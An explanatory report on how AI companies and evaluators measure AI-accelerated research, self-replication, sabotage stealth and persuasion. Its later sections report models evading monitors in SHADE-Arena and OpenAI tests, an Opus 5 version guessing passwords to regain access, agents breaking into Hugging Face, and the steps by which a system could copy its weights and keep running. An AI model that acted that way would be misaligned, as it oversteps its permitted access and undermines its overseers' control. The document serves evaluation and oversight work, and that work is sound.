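The second is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect that AI capabilities as a whole are improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

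Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the threshold would be roughly that much in one year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified the wording after readers noted that it could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a much lower threshold, because twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

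| Policy | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Full replacement of its research staff, or a doubled rate of progress | – |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as much help as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
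| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

These levels aren't equivalent. If AI tripled a company's pace of progress, the company would be over Anthropic's threshold but well short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level describes how good the help is, so a model could reach it without measurably changing the pace of progress.

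### Task scores and the speed of research

One of Anthropic's tests gives a model the code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026, according to BestHub's *Anthropic Warns AI Self‑Improvement Is Accelerating, Calls for Global Pause*. Anthropic estimates that a person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

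By July 2026 Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had both reached gains of about 69 times. Part of that came from inefficiencies in the starting code. When Anthropic had the models start from already optimised code, the gain was 8 times for Mythos 5 and 14 times for Opus 5.

Anthropic used to treat a set of such tasks as a rule-out test for automated research. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two, so the tasks can no longer rule anything out. Anthropic no longer relies on them for its decision. Passing them doesn't show that research has accelerated either. The July system card for Opus 5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, and the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion.

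A huge gain on one task is compatible with a modest gain overall. Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 60 days for everything else and 4 for the coding, so it goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still need 60 days, a gain of 1.67 times. In general, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by:

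1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate the benefit of speeding up one part of a program. With coding still at 40%, a 3-fold gain in coding speed makes the whole project 1.36 times faster, and a 52-fold gain makes it 1.65 times faster. The gain in coding speed grew about 17-fold, but the project would speed up by only another fifth. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at Anthropic, where human review has become the constraint because Claude writes code faster than people can check it.

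The calculation depends on the assumption that AI does not speed up the other 60% of the work. If AI also made that part just 1.3 times faster, it would take 46 days instead of 60, and the whole project would take 50 days, doubling its overall speed. Small improvements in choosing experiments and interpreting results could therefore matter more than any further gain in coding. According to Anthropic, the acceleration so far is mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. But gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared its best model's choice of next step in research sessions with the human's, and the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

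Even doubling the speed of projects would not necessarily double the pace of progress. Many experiments have to wait for computing power, so faster researchers may only add to the number waiting. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of research output, for example, a company would need to quadruple its output to double that pace.

### What companies measure about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. So the evidence has to come from inside AI companies, where outsiders usually can't check it.

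Code is the easiest output to count. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and gentic.news reports a median answer of about four times. Staff were estimating their own output, with nothing to compare their estimates against.

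An earlier survey shows how weak staff answers can be as evidence. Anthropic used the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

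In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, ranging from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fifth level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Claude was at least a close collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

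Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate AI's contribution from internal records such as Slack messages. If those models tend to overrate that contribution, the index's level will be too high. A change in how staff write about their work could also look like a change in how much of it AI does. Still, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be entirely an artefact.

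The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did that part instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from the much larger share that people and Claude do together, and the index doesn't measure how much time they save there.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had met it. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A system that needs help can still save researchers a lot of time, but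 it is far from replacing them.

Both companies have a reason to overstate the numbers, because impressive figures attract customers and investors, and a reason to understate them, because a finding that a model has crossed a threshold brings restrictions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators could check the ratings against the underlying records, or run surveys that give staff no reason to be tactful.

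### Trials with experienced developers

The best-known controlled evidence on AI and programming speed is now out of date, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

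In the trial, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Staff at an AI company could misjudge their own gains in the same way. The trial covered only early-2025 tools, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer.

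METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR didn't trust either figure, because some developers had refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, and probably understates the gain.

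The same problem would affect a trial inside an AI company, perhaps more severely, since almost everyone there now uses AI in their work. A company could still give new models to some teams a few weeks before others and compare how quickly the teams reach results named in advance. That would measure one model's added effect on research work, but not the pace of AI progress as a whole, because a company has only one overall rate of progress and can't randomise it.

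### Open-ended research

If models could complete a research project from question to finding, the 60% of the work that isn't coding would speed up as well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

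This is more independent than anything the companies measured about themselves, and the people judging the results knew the subject better than almost anyone. But they also knew their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. If agents fail on both, their true success rate on such projects could still be as high as 78%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

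Anthropic saw a similar gap in biology between performance on short tasks and on a whole project. It asked models to plan and run a 24-hour campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Of two runs with an early version of Opus 5, one produced 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal, and the other produced none. Opus 5 had done as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better on Anthropic's automated biology tests. In the protein campaign, however, it kept checking its own work instead of producing designs, a problem that a short test with a clear score had not revealed. Three runs can't establish how often this happens, but they show a kind of failure that evaluators should look for.

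### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its automated research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. In July, it based its decision about Opus 5 mostly on its staff's experience of working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior staff.

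It also looked at an index that combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, both above the earlier trend. The interval around Opus 5's score runs from 158.0 to 167.3, so one new model can hardly show whether progress has sped up again. Confirming a change in the trend would take several models, and by then the acceleration would be well under way. The index also can't show whether AI or extra computing power caused the acceleration.

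In the August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe that the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had access to a private version of the report and to extensive other unpublished data. On 5 November, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information.

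Five days later, Anthropic filed an update to its investor prospectus. An earlier version had said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner, the update said that Anthropic had met it, judging by the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, said that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

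Acting on a forecast makes sense here, because if Anthropic waited until it had measured a sustained doubling, it would start adding safeguards only after a long period of very fast progress. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. To judge it, they would want to know what rate Anthropic expects, how it estimated that rate and how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

The policy commits Anthropic, among other measures, to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work once it reaches the threshold. At the end of November, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and proposed legal limits on using AI to improve AI.

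### Could a system copy itself and keep running?

Self-replication was once central to Anthropic's policy. The 2023 version treated 50% success on a set of simpler preparatory tasks as an early sign of the ability, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The next version replaced this with a checkpoint for software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and described the eventual danger as systems that earn money and spend it on running copies of themselves. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but no separate one for self-replication. OpenAI keeps self-replication on its secondary list for further research.

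To replicate, a system has to get its own weights, obtain computers that can run them, install a working copy and keep that copy running. AISI tests these steps separately with a set of tasks called *RepliBench* (2025). In the first results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions. Models could rent servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

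AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that models' success rates on its self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It cautions that the settings were simplified and controlled, and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, so its results are much more independent than a company's test of its own model. But the figures are for 2025 models, and agents have since become far better at related skills such as moving through a computer network.

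A system that completes separate steps 60% of the time would replicate less often than that, because it has to complete every step. If there were four independent steps at 60% each, it would succeed 13% of the time. Whether the copies spread depends on how many attempts each one gets before somebody shuts it down. With five attempts, each copy would produce 0.65 new ones on average and the population would die out, but with ten it would produce 1.3 and the population would grow. None of AISI's component tasks measures how long a copy survives while people are looking for it, which may be the most important number.

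Money is another obstacle that tests of separate tasks measure poorly. If running one copy costs $20 an hour, the copy has to earn about $175,000 a year, steal the money or take over other people's machines. The first step, obtaining the weights, is also much harder for some models than for others. A closed model would have to steal its weights from a developer that guards them, but an open-weight model's weights are already public, so it would only have to complete AISI's other steps.

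An end-to-end test would let an agent try to replicate itself from start to finish on an isolated copy of the internet's main services, while a team tried to find and remove it. Evaluators would record how many copies were still running after a week or a month, and who or what was paying for them. Running the test on the real internet would risk letting the agent spread beyond the evaluators' control.

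### Ability and inclination

AISI tells the model to carry out the self-replication tasks, so the results show what it can do when instructed, but not whether it would try on its own. When a person uses AI to help make a weapon, that person supplies the intention. When a system acts alone, harm requires both the ability and something that leads the system to use it, such as a goal its developer didn't intend or a careless shortcut in an ordinary task. Anthropic's policy lists evidence on these two conditions separately.

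To test ability, testers instruct the model to misbehave. In SHADE-Arena, for example, a model gets an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, and testers measure how often it completes both without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was stealthier than some recent models but less stealthy than Mythos Preview. When OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. A low score is reassuring whatever the model's inclinations, provided the testers drew out its best performance.

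Tests of inclination measure whether a model misbehaves without being told to. When OpenAI reran internal coding tasks, it found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra had also become better at evading monitors when told to, so either result alone would be misleading about the overall change.

Inclination is much harder to rule out, partly because models can recognise a test and because behaviour that is rare in a test may happen often when a model is widely used. A model that never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs could still misbehave in 0.3% of runs. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A failure that occurred once in a million decisions, too rare for a test of ordinary size to find, would have happened about a thousand times.

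Monitoring real work can catch some of these cases. In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless. A separate system that analyses the agents' work afterwards flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones went to a person, according to Mint. When Anthropic used Opus 5 internally, fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored involved attempts to get around restrictions or gain improper access. In one case, an earlier version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

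That explanation is plausible, but it gives only limited reassurance about self-replication. OpenAI's agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to understand how a test was scored, and a system could similarly copy itself to other servers to help it finish a job. Evaluators should therefore also test inclination with ordinary tasks that are hard to finish within the rules but easier with an extra server or a second copy of the model. They should record how often the model takes a server or copies itself without permission.

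## Persuasion and manipulation: measuring the effect on people directly

An AI system could also do harm by changing what people believe or do, for example by swaying votes or talking people out of their money. Evaluators can measure this more directly than they can measure help with weapons, because they can ethically let a chatbot try to change someone's mind about a government policy and see whether it succeeds, without needing to understand how it did so.

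The step from one conversation to large-scale harm remains unmeasured. An effect on an election would depend on how many voters have such conversations, how long the persuasion lasts and what the other side does.

Asking people how persuasive a message seems is a poor substitute for measuring its effect, because their impressions rarely match how far the message changes minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI for rating its o1 model a medium persuasion risk mainly on the basis of such impressions.

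### How the experiments work

Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to talk with an AI system that argues for the statement, a human who argues for it, or an AI system that discusses a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If average agreement rises from 50 to 65 in the AI persuasion group and from 50 to 52 in the neutral group, the AI system's persuasive effect is 13 points. Some researchers ask again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

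A 13-point effect is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot, and some of those who moved may have agreed with the statement from the start. A report should therefore also give the share of opponents who ended up in favour.

The largest early experiment of this kind is out of date as a measure of what models can do, but it still helps explain what makes them persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

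Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point. But the extra claims were less reliable. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence.

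The study also used a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a version of GPT-4o. A policy that covers only the most capable models could therefore miss some very persuasive ones.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Many of the same researchers then compared newer models with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included world championship debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They could prepare in advance and win cash bonuses of up to £1,000.

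In the first two experiments, the AI models moved participants about 14 points on average. Of those who were initially opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking with an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

| Compared with | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
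| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 points |
| Professional canvassers, asking for donations | 14.7 pence of a £1 bonus |

The coached debaters lost to the AI system even though they had practised against it and had seen what it would have said at key moments. They tied with an AI system limited to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half. Without those limits, the models replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information. It might shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at once, but the experiments used only text.

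The set-up may have slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Participants were also talking to strangers. A friend, a doctor or an experienced negotiator might be more persuasive than a canvasser.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

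### Why a donation is stronger evidence

Participants can answer a survey at no cost, and they may say what they think the researchers want to hear. The fourth experiment measured donations, which cost participants money. After talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

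Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as more than three times as effective, but the ratio is much less certain than the difference. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If Claude's lead stays at 14.7 pence, the ratio is about 11 at the low end of that range and 2.3 at the high end. The sums were also small, and participants had only just received the money. When the researchers offered them a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

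Measuring behaviour also matters because the methods that change attitudes most are not always the best at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across models and strategies, the effect on support for a petition barely correlated with the effect on signing it. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

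The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and produced signatures mainly among people who did. A developer that measured only changes in attitude could overlook a model that is very good at mobilising sympathisers. If a new model changed attitudes as much as the last one did, the developer could also wrongly conclude that it was no more dangerous.

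### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Changing someone's mind with true and relevant facts is not usually harmful. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency or appeals to guilt. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. They either told the model to use manipulative tactics or gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read information cards instead.

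In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it didn't. But the two versions were about equally good at changing beliefs about policy. On investments and health, the manipulative version did better on some measures. So counting manipulative tactics isn't enough to predict the effect on people. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on almost every comparison, so a developer can't assume that results from one country hold everywhere.

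The investment task is the closest of these experiments to fraud. Participants could stake a small bonus on the strategy they had discussed with the model. Akbulut and colleagues say it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, so they used small stakes and invented products, and told participants the truth afterwards. A trial of this kind can show that a model gets people to risk a pound, but not how many would hand over their savings to a swindler who contacted them repeatedly for months.

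False claims are a problem even when a model uses no manipulative tactics. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Evaluators should therefore check whether a model's claims are accurate as well as measure its effect on people.

### Would people listen if nobody paid them?

Participants in these experiments are paid, while a voter can ignore a chatbot or close the window. Chen and colleagues argue that an estimate of political influence has to include the cost of getting people's attention. They spent about $200 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. In their survey experiment, a conversation still had an effect of about five percentage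 points a month later, which implies a cost of $74 per persuaded voter.

Chen and colleagues estimated that video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, but they assumed that an advertisement is only 1% as effective in real life as in a survey, the lowest guess among 12 experts. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median expert's guess of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of the chatbot's cost. The study also used models from 2024 and early 2025 that were about as persuasive as advertisements, and newer models may be more persuasive.

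Evidence from 2026 partly answers the objection, because some people now talk with AI about politics without being paid. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent voters over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations with its AI agents, or about 12 per thousand messages. Other voters start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. In an October survey cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Before the local elections in May, nearly 5% of voters in Britain had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, according to Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*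 (2026).

A chatbot's total effect on voters depends heavily on how many people it reaches. In experiments reported in AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention after talking with a partisan chatbot, and about a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later. If the texting firm's 35,000 conversations had worked equally well, they would have changed about 1,400 intentions at first and 470 after a month. That is probably too high, since people answering a campaign text may pay less attention than paid participants. But at the same rates, ten million conversations would produce more than 130,000 changes that remained after a month. All these figures are for stated voting intentions, not actual votes.

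Chatbots can influence voters even without instructions to persuade them. Most people who consult chatbots about elections are using models without such instructions. Asharq Al-Awsat reports a Yale study in which ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations once users had shared their political views, and Claude did so in 40%. The advice can also be wrong. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* describes a test during Hungary's 2026 election. When given a detailed profile of a fictional voter who matched the opposition party Tisza, ChatGPT failed to recommend the party in 90% of attempts. The researchers did not claim that chatbots had affected the election result.

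This evidence shows that chatbots reach voters, but not that they change election results. A campaign that texts voters could help find out by randomly choosing whom to contact and comparing turnout between the people it contacted and those it didn't. Researchers could also test whether repeated conversations have a larger effect, since most experiments have measured the effect of just one. They would also need to know what the conversations replace, because a chatbot that takes the place of a misleading advertisement could leave voters better informed.

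### Which companies treat manipulation as a threat

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, in September 2025, and the April 2026 version still lists it as a form of misuse. The category covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold for this category exploratory and says it helps the company track models with this ability.

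OpenAI covers manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* but no longer in its *Preparedness Framework*. It said it dropped persuasion because the risk did not meet the conditions for inclusion, and that it would deal with political manipulation by setting rules for its products and investigating misuse.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no threshold for manipulation. In an October 2024 version, the company said it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it. That reason is weaker now, because researchers have measured the effect of a single conversation more thoroughly than almost any other dangerous capability. It still applies to effects on whole societies.

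The effects fade over several months, which supports OpenAI's decision, since one of its conditions is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. But an effect that lasts until polling day can change the result of an election, and that result stands after the effect fades.

Google DeepMind's public definition doesn't specify how large a change in beliefs counts as "substantial", so there is no way to tell whether a measured effect of 14 points meets the threshold. The threshold would need a number before experiments could test it. One option is the cost of each change of mind that lasts a month, compared with the cost of achieving the same change through ordinary advertising.
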